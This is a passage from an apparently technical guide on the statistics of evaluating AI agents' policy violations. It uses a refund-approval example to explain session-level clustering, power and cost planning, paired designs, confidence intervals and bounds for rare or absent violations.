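When sessions are cheap, the tester should plan with a ρ near the top of the plausible range. Guessing too high wastes money on extra sessions but still gives a usable result, whereas a guess that is too low can leave the evaluation with too few sessions to be useful.

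When sessions are expensive, the tester can start with 73 per model and use them to re-estimate the within-session correlation ρ, separately for each model and without looking at the gap between the models. If ρ is higher than planned, the tester adds sessions, up to a limit set beforehand. Adding sessions because the gap is nearly significant would raise the false-positive rate.

### The cheapest number of decisions per session

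Let C_s be the cost of a session before its first graded decision, including starting the environment and having the agent read the policy, and let C_d be the cost of each graded decision. A budget of B per model buys n = B/(C_s + mC_d) sessions. Putting this into the variance formula gives

Var(rate) = p(1 − p)/B × (C_s + mC_d) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m. One is mC_dρ, which grows with m, and the other is C_s(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

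m = √[(C_s/C_d) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If starting a session costs 20 times as much as a decision and the within-session correlation ρ is 0.3, the best number of decisions per session is √(20 × 0.7/0.3), or about 7. It rises to about 13 if ρ is 0.1 and falls to between 4 and 5 if ρ is 0.5.

The table applies this to the refund example at ρ = 0.3, with invented prices of $2 to start a session and 10 cents per decision.

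| Decisions per session | Sessions per model for power of 0.80 | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | $412 |
| 3 | 105 | $242 |
| 5 | 87 | $218 |
| 7 | 79 | $213 |
| 10 | 73 | $219 |
| 20 | 66 | $264 |
| 40 | 63 | $378 |

Running five to ten decisions per session costs at most 3% more than the minimum, so the tester doesn't need to know the prices or ρ precisely. Running either one or 40 decisions per session costs nearly twice the minimum.

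Extra decisions per session are worthwhile only because they take fewer resources than new sessions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves that when repeating a run on one variant of a task takes as many resources as a run on a new variant, the tester should run the agent once on each variant. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for questions. With 400 runs and typical variances, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

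The formula assumes that every decision costs the same, but later ones usually cost more. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested sent the model all earlier messages again at every step. Suppose the refund instructions are 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge), each request adds 1,000, and the agent calls the model once per request. The model then reads 95,000 tokens over ten requests and 290,000 over twenty. If each decision costs more than the previous one by a tenth of the first decision's cost, the best number of decisions per session in the example falls from 7 to 5 or 6.

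Many providers charge less for text already stored in a prompt cache, and this discount can affect cost more than the length of the queue does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another, a difference due mostly to caching. So the tester should take both prices from the usage logs of a few real sessions.

Lengthening the refund queue by one graded decision adds three requests, because the queue has two permitted requests for every forbidden one. Grading a forbidden request that is already in the queue takes almost no extra work, so the tester should grade them all.

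### Running both models on the same scenarios

Some scenarios tempt every model more than others. If model A happens to get more of the tempting ones, it looks worse than it is. Giving both models the same scenarios and analysing the difference within each scenario removes this source of error. The number of scenarios needed, with one session per model in each, is

n = 7.85 × [V_A + V_B − 2r√(V_A V_B)]/(p_B − p_A)²

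V_A and V_B are the variances of the two models' session rates, each given by p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], and r is the correlation between the models' rates on the same scenario. With ten decisions per session and ρ = 0.3, the refund evaluation needs 73 scenarios if r is 0, 52 if r is 0.3 and 38 if r is 0.5.

On ordinary question sets, a paired design often needs far fewer questions than the unpaired formula gives. Kotawala found a median 2.15-fold reduction across 40 comparisons between models. Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake when using common power calculators. To tell 65% from 60% when r is 0.30, a tester needs 1,028 paired questions. A user who takes the per-model figure from G*Power or R's pwr package and multiplies it by 1 − r gets 515, about half the correct number, because the calculation leaves out one model's variance.

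Pairing will often help less with agents, because it can't remove the variation between runs of the same scenario. The correlation r can't exceed the square root of the product of the two models' ICCs for repeated runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues measured ICCs of 0.304 and 0.629 for two models, so r is at most 0.44 there.

The scenarios also have to differ from one another. If all 50 refund sessions contain the same thirty requests in different orders, pairing removes only the effect of the order. Fifty different sets of requests would make the results apply more widely, and pairing would cancel much of the extra variation between sets. Until the tester has an estimate of r, the safe plan is to run the models on the same scenarios but choose the number of sessions as if r were 0.

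### Simulating the plan

The formulas rely on the normal approximation, which can be poor when a few sessions contain most of the violations. A simulation can estimate power instead, by generating many artificial evaluations with known violation rates for the two models and calculating the fraction in which the planned test detects the difference. If the two rates are set equal, the fraction in which the test finds a difference is the false-positive rate.

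That second check can expose a faulty analysis before you spend any money. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) simulated 400 data sets per setting, with differences between tasks fitted to pilot runs. The simplest version of one planned test had a false-positive rate of 19% to 20%, and splitting the random seeds reduced it to 7%. The simulation included only task-level noise, so the real error rates could be higher.

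Ready-made tools don't fully cover this case. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that can estimate power by simulation, but the library's correlation setting links two models' scores on the same item, not the decisions within a session. Chandrahas calls that setting indicative only.

The short program below handles separate sessions for each model. For a paired design, the tester would draw correlated session probabilities for the two models and test the differences within scenarios. To study carry-over, the tester would replace the fixed session probability with one that changes after each decision.

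The tester runs the program for each affordable allocation, with ρ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and chooses the cheapest one that keeps power at 0.80 for the highest ρ that seems plausible. At the invented prices, a reasonable plan from the formulas is to start with ten decisions in each of 73 sessions per model, for $219, and reserve enough money to reach 108 sessions per model, for $324 in total. With 5,000 repetitions, the simulated power is accurate to about one percentage point.

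```
choose n (sessions per model), m (decisions per session),
       pA, pB (violation rates), rhoA, rhoB (correlations above 0)

detections = 0
repeat 5,000 times:
    for each model, with its own p and rho:
        alpha = p * (1 - rho) / rho
        beta  = (1 - p) * (1 - rho) / rho
        repeat n times:
            q = random draw from Beta(alpha, beta)
            v = random draw from Binomial(m, q)
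            store v / m as one session rate
    gap = mean(rates of B) - mean(rates of A)
    se  = sqrt(variance(rates of A) / n + variance(rates of B) / n)
    if |gap| > 1.96 * se:
        detections = detections + 1

power = detections / 5,000

run again with pB = pA:
    detections / 5,000 is now the false-positive rate
```

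## Computing intervals and tests that respect sessions

Suppose the tester has run the first eight refund sessions with each model. The table shows how many of the ten forbidden requests each model approved in each session.

| Model | Violations in each session | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 24 of 80 | 30% |

(Model B's long-run rate is 20%, but in a sample this small an observed rate of 30% is unremarkable.)

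Treating each model's 80 decisions as independent overstates the evidence that the models differ. It gives the 20-point gap a standard error of 6.1 points, a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points, and a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the models don't differ) of 0.001. An analysis that allows for correlation within sessions gives an interval about twice as wide, which includes zero.

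### One number per session

The simplest remedy is to replace each session with its own violation rate, so that model A contributes eight numbers instead of 80. The tester then compares the two sets of eight with an ordinary t-test. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where s is the standard deviation of a model's session rates and n is its number of sessions. Here s is 17.7 points for A and 28.8 for B, so the standard error is 12.0 points. With so few sessions, the t-test multiplies it by about 2.19 instead of 1.96. The interval runs from −6 to +46 points, and the p-value is 0.12.

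This method estimates the difference between the models' average session rates. The tester doesn't need to know ρ, because any correlation within sessions has already made the session rates more spread out. The method assumes that the sessions are independent and that the averages are roughly normally distributed. Normality is doubtful for eight rates of which five are zero, but it is usually a reasonable assumption with 50 sessions.

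A permutation test doesn't assume normality. If the two models behave identically, the model names on the sessions are interchangeable. The tester can therefore divide the 16 sessions into two groups of eight in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least 20 points in either direction. Of the 12,870 divisions, 1,852 have a gap that large, so the p-value is 0.14. With more sessions, a random sample of divisions is enough.

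The permutation test's smallest possible p-value depends on the number of sessions. Some of the comparisons by Zheng and colleagues had three runs on each side. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value could not go below 0.10 however large the effect was. With four sessions per model, the minimum is 0.029. The test also checks whether the models' sessions differ in any way, not only in their average rate. When the models have different numbers of sessions, a difference in spread alone can distort the test's false-positive rate.

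If both models ran the same scenarios, the tester takes the difference between their scores in each scenario and flips the signs of those differences at random. Chandrahas's library includes this test and tries every pattern of signs when there are 12 items or fewer. For the refund evaluation, each item must be a whole scenario, because flipping the sign for each request separately would again treat the requests as independent. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six scenarios.

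### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error keeps every decision in the data but allows decisions from the same session to be correlated. Evan Miller gives this formula for N scores in separate clusters:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE is the naive standard error, s_ic is the score on decision i in session c, and s̄ is the average of all scores. The triple sum covers every pair of different decisions within each session. If both decisions in a pair are violations or both are correct, the product of their scores' deviations from s̄ is positive, which increases the standard error. If the decisions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and only the naive standard error remains.

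A shortcut gives almost exactly the same answer. Each session's deviation is its observed number of violations minus the number expected at the model's overall rate. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, divided by the total number of decisions. Model A's overall rate implies one violation per session, so its deviations are −1 in five sessions and 0, 1 and 4 in the other three. The squares add up to 22, so the standard error is √22/80, or 5.9 percentage points, compared with a naive 3.4. For model B, the figures are 9.5 and 5.1. The standard error of the gap between the models is 11.2 points.

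The correction varies a lot between tests. Miller's threefold increase on the reading test DROP is the largest of three he reports. RACE-H, another reading test, has only three or four questions per passage, and its standard error rose by 10%. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose by 88%. With ten versions of a question per cluster, an 88% increase implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 used in many of the refund calculations.

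Clustered standard errors assume that sessions are independent, but they allow any pattern of correlation within a session, whether it fades with the distance between decisions or comes from carry-over. They need a good number of sessions, because the standard errors tend to be too small when there are few. When both models run the same scenarios, the same formula applies to the differences between their scores.

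Accounting for clustering can change a study's conclusion. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents use more tokens when reviewing poorly maintained code. In the pilot, three models each reviewed the same 45 proposed code changes. The effect appeared significant when all the reviews were pooled as if they were independent (p = 0.044), but not when they were clustered by code change (p = 0.19) or by repository (p = 0.25).

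The three models' reviews were not independent, because a change that was expensive for one model to review tended to be expensive for the others. The intraclass correlation was 0.581, which for three reviews per change gives a design effect of 2.16, so the pooled reviews contained less than half the information that the same number of independent reviews would have. The researchers reported the p-value of 0.044 as a mistake for others to avoid. Their main study analysed each model separately on 465 new changes, and all three models did spend more on poorly maintained code. The higher p-values therefore correctly reflected how little the pilot could prove, but they were not evidence that the effect was absent.

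### Redrawing whole sessions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as the population and drawing new samples from it. A cluster bootstrap draws whole sessions, with all their decisions, which preserves the correlation within sessions.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 8 of model A's sessions at random, with replacement
    draw 8 of model B's sessions at random, with replacement
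    rate A = violations in A's drawn sessions / decisions in them
    rate B = violations in B's drawn sessions / decisions in them
    store rate B - rate A

95% interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored gaps
```

"With replacement" means one session can appear several times in a redraw while another doesn't appear at all. For the eight refund sessions, the interval runs from about −1 to +42 points.

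| Method | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, 80 decisions per model | 6.1 points | 8 to 32 | 0.001 |
| t-test on session rates | 12.0 points | −6 to 46 | 0.12 |
| Permutation of sessions | not needed | not calculated | 0.14 |
| Clustered standard error | 11.2 points | −2 to 42 | 0.07 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 11.2 points | −1 to 42 | not calculated |

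The last two methods give narrower intervals than the t-test because they don't adjust for the small number of sessions. With eight sessions, their standard errors are about 6% too small, and they also use a smaller multiplier than the t-test. At 50 sessions per model, both differences nearly disappear, and the choice among the four methods that respect sessions hardly matters.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an average score unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. That seems right for a plain violation rate. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose intervals have no convenient formula, such as the ratio of two models' rates or the median value of a forbidden refund.

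The bootstrap works badly when a few sessions dominate the data. One session contains five of model A's eight violations, and 34% of redraws leave it out. The interval then depends heavily on whether the original sample included such a session. If the sample contains no violations, every redraw also contains none and the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. That case needs other methods.

### Models that use every decision

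Regression models can also estimate how the violation rate changes with refund size or the request's position in the queue. Different models account for correlation within sessions in different ways.

To use generalised estimating equations (GEE), the tester writes a formula for the average violation rate, with terms such as the model and the refund amount. The tester also supplies a working guess about the correlation, usually that every pair of decisions in a session is equally correlated. The software uses that guess to weight the data, then calculates clustered standard errors from the data. If the guess is wrong, the estimates are less precise, but the standard errors are still valid if there are enough sessions. A common rule of thumb is at least 40. With fewer, the standard errors are usually too small unless the software applies a small-sample correction.

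A mixed model gives each session its own tendency to produce violations and assumes a distribution for those tendencies, usually normal on the log-odds scale. It can separate several sources of variation, such as scenario, session and grader. It is also more sensitive to wrong assumptions, because its standard errors depend on the assumed distribution and on earlier decisions not affecting later ones once the session's tendency is accounted for.

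Readers can also misread the overall violation rate from a mixed model. Suppose the log-odds of a violation average −3 across an agent's sessions, with a standard deviation of 2. The median session has a violation rate of 5%, but the average over all sessions is 13%, because a minority of sessions have very high rates. GEE estimates the 13% average, while a mixed model's usual coefficients correspond to the 5%, so a tester using a mixed model has to average the rates over sessions before reporting an overall rate.

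Small clusters limit what a mixed model can estimate. In their main study, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues gave each repository its own baseline cost. They didn't let the effect of code quality vary between repositories, because the 246 repositories averaged 1.89 code changes each, too few to estimate that variation. In some exploratory analyses, the estimated variation between repositories was exactly zero, which reduces the mixed model to an ordinary regression that treats every row as independent. The researchers switched to clustered standard errors in those cases, and a tester with few refund sessions may need to do the same.

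A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers as a mixed model but also needs a prior distribution, a statement of which values are plausible before the data arrive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe one for clustered yes-or-no scores:

θ_c ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the overall rate, θ_c is the rate in cluster c, and d controls how similar the clusters are. This is the beta-binomial model from the earlier power calculations in different notation, with ρ equal to 1/(d + 1). The analysis produces a range of plausible values for θ and ρ together, so the interval for the violation rate accounts for uncertainty about ρ.

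The result is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. *LearnLM* (2024) used this approach outside agent testing. People played learners and experts assessed AI tutoring systems, several times each, and the researchers used Bayesian hierarchical regressions to avoid overstating their certainty. HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations.

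*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a toolkit for small AI evaluations that avoids priors and uses conventional confidence intervals. Its authors grant that Bayesian methods suit small studies, can use earlier information, and give the probability statements that people wrongly read into confidence intervals. For the refund evaluation, earlier results on the same queue could supply a prior for ρ, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. A tester who uses such a prior should repeat the analysis with a different reasonable one and report whether the conclusion changes.

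### Sessions of different lengths

Pooling the decisions and averaging the session rates give the same answer when every session has ten graded decisions, but the two methods can rank the models in opposite orders when the number of decisions varies. Suppose half of the sessions contain five forbidden requests and half contain 15, and the models behave as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
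| Rate in short sessions | 10% | 24% |
| Rate in long sessions | 20% | 12% |
| All decisions pooled | 17.5% | 15% |
| Average of session rates | 15% | 18% |

Model A looks worse when the tester pools the decisions, because long sessions supply three quarters of them, but Model B looks worse when each session counts equally. Both calculations are correct. The pooled rate is the chance that the model approves a forbidden request chosen at random, which matters to a shop that loses money on each such approval. The average session rate is the rate to expect in a session chosen at random. Miller's formula applies to the pooled rate, and the t-test on session rates applies to the average. The bootstrap works for either if the tester recalculates the chosen rate, including its denominator, in every redraw.

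GEE gives a third estimate. With equal correlation between all pairs of decisions in a session, it weights a session of m decisions by m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which reflects how much information the session contains. At ρ = 0.3, a session of 15 decisions gets only 1.27 times the weight of a session of five. With these weights, the estimated rates are 15.6% for A and 17.3% for B. The weights are efficient if short and long sessions have the same underlying rate. If they don't, the estimate is a compromise that depends on ρ and is hard to interpret.

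The tester should choose between the pooled and average rates before running any sessions, and should check whether the rate varies with session length. If the agent's behavior determines when a session ends, the rate per planted request is safer than either.

### Several sessions from one scenario

Fifty sessions from ten scenarios, five per scenario, are not 50 independent observations, so the earlier design-effect formula applies again, this time to sessions within scenarios. If scenarios account for half of the variance between session rates, the design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. Resampling sessions as if they were unrelated would then make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7.

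The unit to redraw depends on the claim. The tester redraws whole scenarios, keeping each one's sessions together, if the claim is about new refund scenarios, but redraws sessions within each scenario if the claim is about only these ten. If both models ran every scenario, a redraw should take both models' sessions together so that the comparison keeps the benefit of pairing.

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) calculated intervals at both levels in *When Delay Meets Drift*. They tested a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, with 20 starting positions for each, under 20 combinations of camera angle and computing delay. They wanted to see whether an unfamiliar camera angle and a delay together caused more safety violations than the sum of their separate effects.

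| Camera shift and delay | Extra violations from the combination | Interval, redrawing 200 task-and-start pairs | Interval, redrawing 10 whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°, 400 ms | 33.5 points | 25 to 43 | 23 to 45 |
| 60°, 200 ms | 16.5 points | 8 to 24 | 3 to 32 |
| 45°, 200 ms | 8.0 points | 3 to 13 | 4 to 12 |
| 30°, 50 ms | −4.0 points | −8 to just below 0 | −8 to just above 0 |

Six combinations had a significantly positive result when the researchers redrew pairs, and all six remained significant when they redrew tasks. The small negative result was significant only when they redrew pairs. The interval for a 60° shift with a 200-millisecond delay nearly doubled in width, because that combination was harmful in some tasks and harmless in others. One interval in the table became slightly narrower, which can happen by chance with only ten tasks. With so few tasks, the task-level intervals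 are also probably somewhat too narrow.

### Too few sessions for the usual formulas

Clustered standard errors and the 1.96 multiplier rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well the theorem holds in small evaluations by simulating data with known success rates and counting how often the intervals contained the true rate. They used samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 scores, with 200 data sets for each of 100 true rates.

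Even with 100 independent scores, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap's coverage was also too low in small samples. In the clustered experiment, neither the naive interval nor the clustered one reached its stated coverage. For a single rate from independent scores, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%. For clustered data they favour Bayesian methods, because good alternatives are harder to find.

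Their clustered simulation is harsher than most refund evaluations. They drew d at random from a gamma distribution with mean 1, which makes ρ exceed 0.3 in about 90% of the simulated data sets. Their largest samples also had only 100 scores, compared with 500 decisions per model in the full refund evaluation. The warning therefore applies directly to eight sessions of ten decisions but less strongly to 50 sessions. It matters again if the tester splits the results into smaller groups, since dividing 50 sessions among five kinds of product leaves only ten sessions for each.

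With fewer than about 20 sessions per model, a t-test or permutation test on session rates is the safest conventional choice. A Wilson interval is suitable for the session-level rate, which has one yes-or-no result per session, but not for the pooled decisions, because it would treat decisions from the same session as independent.

### Correlation between neighbouring trials

Some evaluations draw a conclusion from a single session, which leaves no other sessions to redraw. *CogArena*, for example, tests for human patterns of choice within each session. To allow for correlation between successive choices, its scoring reduces the sample size for tests of a proportion:

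n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the correlation between neighbouring trials. With 60 trials and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20.

The researchers checked this against a moving-block bootstrap, which redraws runs of consecutive trials instead of single trials and so preserves any dependence within a run. By default, each run was two to five trials long. Repeating 920 tests this way changed 5.5% of the grades and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Among the proportion tests, 26 grades rose and none fell, so the simple formula had overcorrected for the dependence. But in tests comparing two conditions within a session, the original approximation had undercorrected. Its p-values were too small by a median factor of 2.4, and the researchers replaced them with p-values from the block bootstrap.

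Fixed blocks of ten trials changed 12.2% of the grades. Short blocks can miss dependence that lasts longer than the block, but long blocks leave few to resample. Neither correction can distinguish dependence from a real trend, so an agent that steadily improves loses some credit for the improvement.

A block bootstrap within one session also can't show how another session would turn out. If the agent misread the policy at the start, that misreading affects every block. The refund evaluation has many sessions, so the tester should resample whole sessions, which preserves the dependence between decisions in a session however far apart they are and doesn't require choosing a block length.

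### Whether the session is the only legitimate unit

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), criticised researchers who counted repeated samples as independent replicates of a treatment. If an ecologist warms one pond, leaves another cold and takes 50 water samples from each, the experiment still has only one pond per treatment. On this view, the treatment in the refund evaluation is the choice of model, which the tester applies to a whole session. The ten requests in a session are like ten samples from one pond, so only the sessions count as independent replicates.

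Zheng and colleagues cite Hurlbert and treat each group of eight model copies as one observation, because copies that talk to one another influence each other. In one scenario, they compared two kinds of groups: those that had received private instructions and talked, and those that had done neither. An analysis of individual agents gave a p-value of 0.002 for the difference in how far their questionnaire answers had shifted. A permutation test on whole groups gave 0.0545, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the second scenario, the p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.03. Part of the change may come from the different type of test. The main comparison, which isolated the effect of talking, remained significant in both scenarios with groups as the unit.

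Refund decisions in one session can also influence each other through carry-over, so the same reasoning applies to them. Another reason to use a t-test on session rates is that it is easy to check and leaves the tester few choices that could affect the result.

Those who prefer to model every decision argue that a model can allow for the correlation between decisions in a session and still learn from differences within the session. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent approves large forbidden refunds more often than small ones, and every session contains five of each. With 50 sessions, a 10% violation rate and ρ = 0.3 between every pair of decisions in a session, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. The naive formula gives 2.7, which is too large because a misread policy affects both kinds of request and cancels out of the comparison. If half of the sessions contained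 only large refunds and half only small ones, the standard error would be 5.2 points. Correlation within sessions therefore makes comparisons within a session more precise and comparisons between sessions less precise.

A tester who strictly follows Hurlbert can also answer that question, by calculating one difference per session and analysing the 50 differences. This is awkward when the tester wants to study amount, product and queue position together, or when some sessions contain no large refunds. A regression on every decision handles these cases more easily.

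The two sides disagree less than they seem to about comparing models A and B, because modelling individual decisions adds almost nothing when sessions are equally long. Each session uses only one model, so the precision of a sound decision-level analysis depends on the number of sessions, as it does in a session-level analysis. In the eight-session example, the clustered standard error from all 160 decisions was 11.2 points, compared with 12.0 from the session rates.

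It is risky to analyse decisions as independent because the estimate of ρ doesn't differ significantly from zero. With eight sessions, that test will often miss a correlation large enough to double the standard error. The same problem arises when a mixed model's estimate of the variation between sessions is zero, because the model then treats the decisions as independent. The tester should therefore choose the session as the unit for comparing models A and B before seeing the data, and use decision-level models for questions about the requests themselves. If a mixed model shows a significant difference between A and B that the session rates don't support, the tester should trust the analysis of session rates.

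## When violations are rare or absent

Suppose model A approves no forbidden requests in any of the 50 refund sessions. Its observed rate is 0%, and the textbook formula and the bootstrap both give that rate an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues point out that such an interval wrongly suggests certainty. The tester needs a different calculation to find out how high model A's true violation rate could still be.

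### The rule of three

If each of N independent trials has probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 in the rule of three is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use when a drug trial shows no cases of a particular side effect. The rule also applies to language models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that 100,000 sampled responses have a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%.

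The bound is one-sided. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval it becomes 3.7.

### Four bounds from the same clean sessions

The rule requires independent trials, and the 50 clean sessions contain either 500 trials or 50, depending on what the tester counts.

Counting decisions gives 3/500, or 0.6%. This is a valid bound on the decision-level rate only if ρ is 0.

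Counting sessions gives an upper bound of 5.8% (the approximation 3/50 gives 6%). This bounds the session-level rate and requires only that the sessions are independent. It also bounds the decision-level rate, whatever the within-session correlation. The share of decisions that are violations is zero in a clean session and at most 1 in any other, so its average over all sessions can't exceed the share of sessions with a violation. The two rates are equal when every session with a violation consists entirely of violations.

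A tester willing to assume ρ = 0.3 can get a figure in between. In the beta-binomial model, α + β is then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the chance of a clean session is the product given earlier. For 50 clean sessions to have a 5% chance, each must be clean with probability 0.05^(1/50), or 0.942. Setting the product equal to 0.942 and solving for p gives 1.4%.

The tester could instead divide the 500 decisions by the design effect of 3.7, which leaves 135 effective decisions and a bound of 3/135, or 2.2%. The design effect describes a variance, so it isn't obvious that it should work for a count of zero, but an inequality justifies it. If K is the number of violations in a session, then

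P(K ≥ 1) ≥ (mean of K)² / (mean of K²)

With m decisions per session and a design effect D, the right side is about mp/D when p is small. Observing n clean sessions bounds P(K ≥ 1) at about 3/n, so p is at most about 3D/(nm). This bound holds for any pattern of violations with the assumed ρ, but the 1.4% also requires the beta distribution. For instance, if most sessions never contain a violation and a few have a violation rate of about 31%, ρ is still 0.3 but the bound is 1.9%.

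| Upper bound on the decision-level rate | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | All decisions are independent |
| 1.4% | ρ = 0.3, and session rates follow a beta distribution |
| 2.2% | ρ = 0.3, with any pattern of violations |
| 5.8% | Only that sessions are independent |

### Why clean sessions can't reveal ρ

When every decision has the same grade, the pilot formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The tester also can't infer ρ from a clean result, because different combinations of violation rate and ρ can make that result equally likely. For example, the chance of 50 clean sessions is 5% with a violation rate of 0.6% and ρ = 0, with a rate of 1.4% and ρ = 0.3 in the beta-binomial model, and with a rate of 5.8% and ρ = 1.

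High correlation also makes a model that sometimes commits violations more likely to pass by chance. A model that commits violations in 1% of its decisions would complete 50 sessions without one 0.7% of the time if ρ were 0, but 61% of the time if ρ were 1.

Engineers who certify software from failure-free tests also have to account for possible correlation between tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a case in which doubts about independence hardly change the final confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the effect of assuming independence ranges from almost nothing to dangerous optimism, depending on the details, and that seeing no failures can lead to less confidence in a system than seeing some.

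In the refund example, suppose model A had committed five violations, each in a different session. With ρ = 0.3 and a 1% violation rate, five sessions with violations would each contain exactly one only about 2% of the time, so this pattern would be evidence that ρ is lower. At ρ = 0.1, the upper bound would be about 4%, below the 5.8% that the clean sessions support without any assumption about ρ.

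When the data contain no violations, ρ therefore has to be estimated from other data, such as the sessions of an older model that did commit violations on the same queue. That estimate may be too low if the developer has since trained away the ordinary slips, because the remaining violations may come mostly from rare sessions in which the agent misreads the policy, which would raise ρ. Any bound between 0.6% and 5.8% should come with its assumption about ρ, for example "at most 2.2% if ρ is no higher than 0.3".

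Bayesian methods also require an assumption, the prior. For 50 clean sessions, a uniform prior on the session-level rate gives a 95% upper bound of 5.7%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0% and 100% and gives 3.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way, and recommends a prior that explicitly states what the analyst already knows. The clustered model that Bowyer and colleagues describe gives a bound of about 3.5% on the decision-level rate. This is higher than the 2.2% mainly because their prior favours high correlation, and the clean sessions provide little evidence against it.

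### All the violations in one or two sessions

Now suppose model A approves eight forbidden requests out of 500, a rate of 1.6%. The uncertainty depends heavily on where those eight fall.

| Where the eight violations fall | Cluster bootstrap, decision-level rate | Exact interval, session-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| All in one session | 0% to 4.8% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| Four in each of two sessions | 0% to 4.0% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
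| One in each of eight sessions | 0.6% to 2.6% | 7.2% to 29.1% |

In the first row, the bootstrap redraws differ only in how often they include the one bad session. It is missing from 36% of them, which gives a rate of 0%, so the lower limit is 0%. That is impossible, because the agent has already committed violations. Only about 2% of redraws include the session more than three times, so the upper limit is three times 1.6%. This limit doesn't account for bad sessions that the sample missed, or for how much worse they might be than this one.

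The nominal 95% bootstrap interval also contains the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If 2% of model A's sessions go wrong like this, 36% of evaluations with 50 sessions will include no such session, and their intervals will run from 0% to 0%. The interval can therefore contain the true rate in at most 64% of evaluations.

Qiu measured a similar failure on SWE-bench Verified. Resampling whole repositories gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 82% of the time with four repositories, 53% with two and never with one. Widening the ordinary interval by a design effect estimated from earlier submissions brought coverage close to 95%. This correction doesn't work when an evaluation finds no violations, because the ordinary interval then has zero width and multiplying it still gives zero. The tester has to apply the design effect from earlier data to the rule of three instead.

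The exact interval in the table comes from the binomial distribution and uses one yes-or-no result per session. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* recommends exact intervals for clinical trials with few or no adverse events, because the usual approximations are inaccurate in such trials. The upper limit of 10.6% also applies to the decision-level rate, but it is pessimistic because it allows for sessions in which all ten decisions are violations.

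A Bayesian beta-binomial model uses the counts as well. With the priors that Bowyer and colleagues chose, 49 clean sessions and one with eight violations give a decision-level interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. The interval excludes zero and allows for unseen bad sessions, but with only one bad session observed, the priors strongly influence it.

### Rare sessions and rare decisions

The benefit of grading more decisions per session depends on whether the risk is spread evenly across sessions or concentrated in a few. Two hypothetical agents both approve 0.2% of forbidden requests overall. The first has the same small risk on every request. The second misreads the policy in one session out of 250 and approves half of the forbidden requests in that session, but approves none in the others. The table shows the chance that an evaluation catches at least one violation.

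| Evaluation | Small risk on every request | One dangerous session in 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sessions of 1 decision | 10% | 10% |
| 50 sessions of 10 decisions | 63% | 18% |
| 50 sessions of 40 decisions | 98% | 18% |
| 200 sessions of 10 decisions | 98% | 55% |
| 750 sessions of 10 decisions | above 99% | 95% |

For the second agent, grading ten decisions per session is enough to detect almost every dangerous session in the sample. Grading more decisions per session would not increase the number of dangerous sessions sampled.

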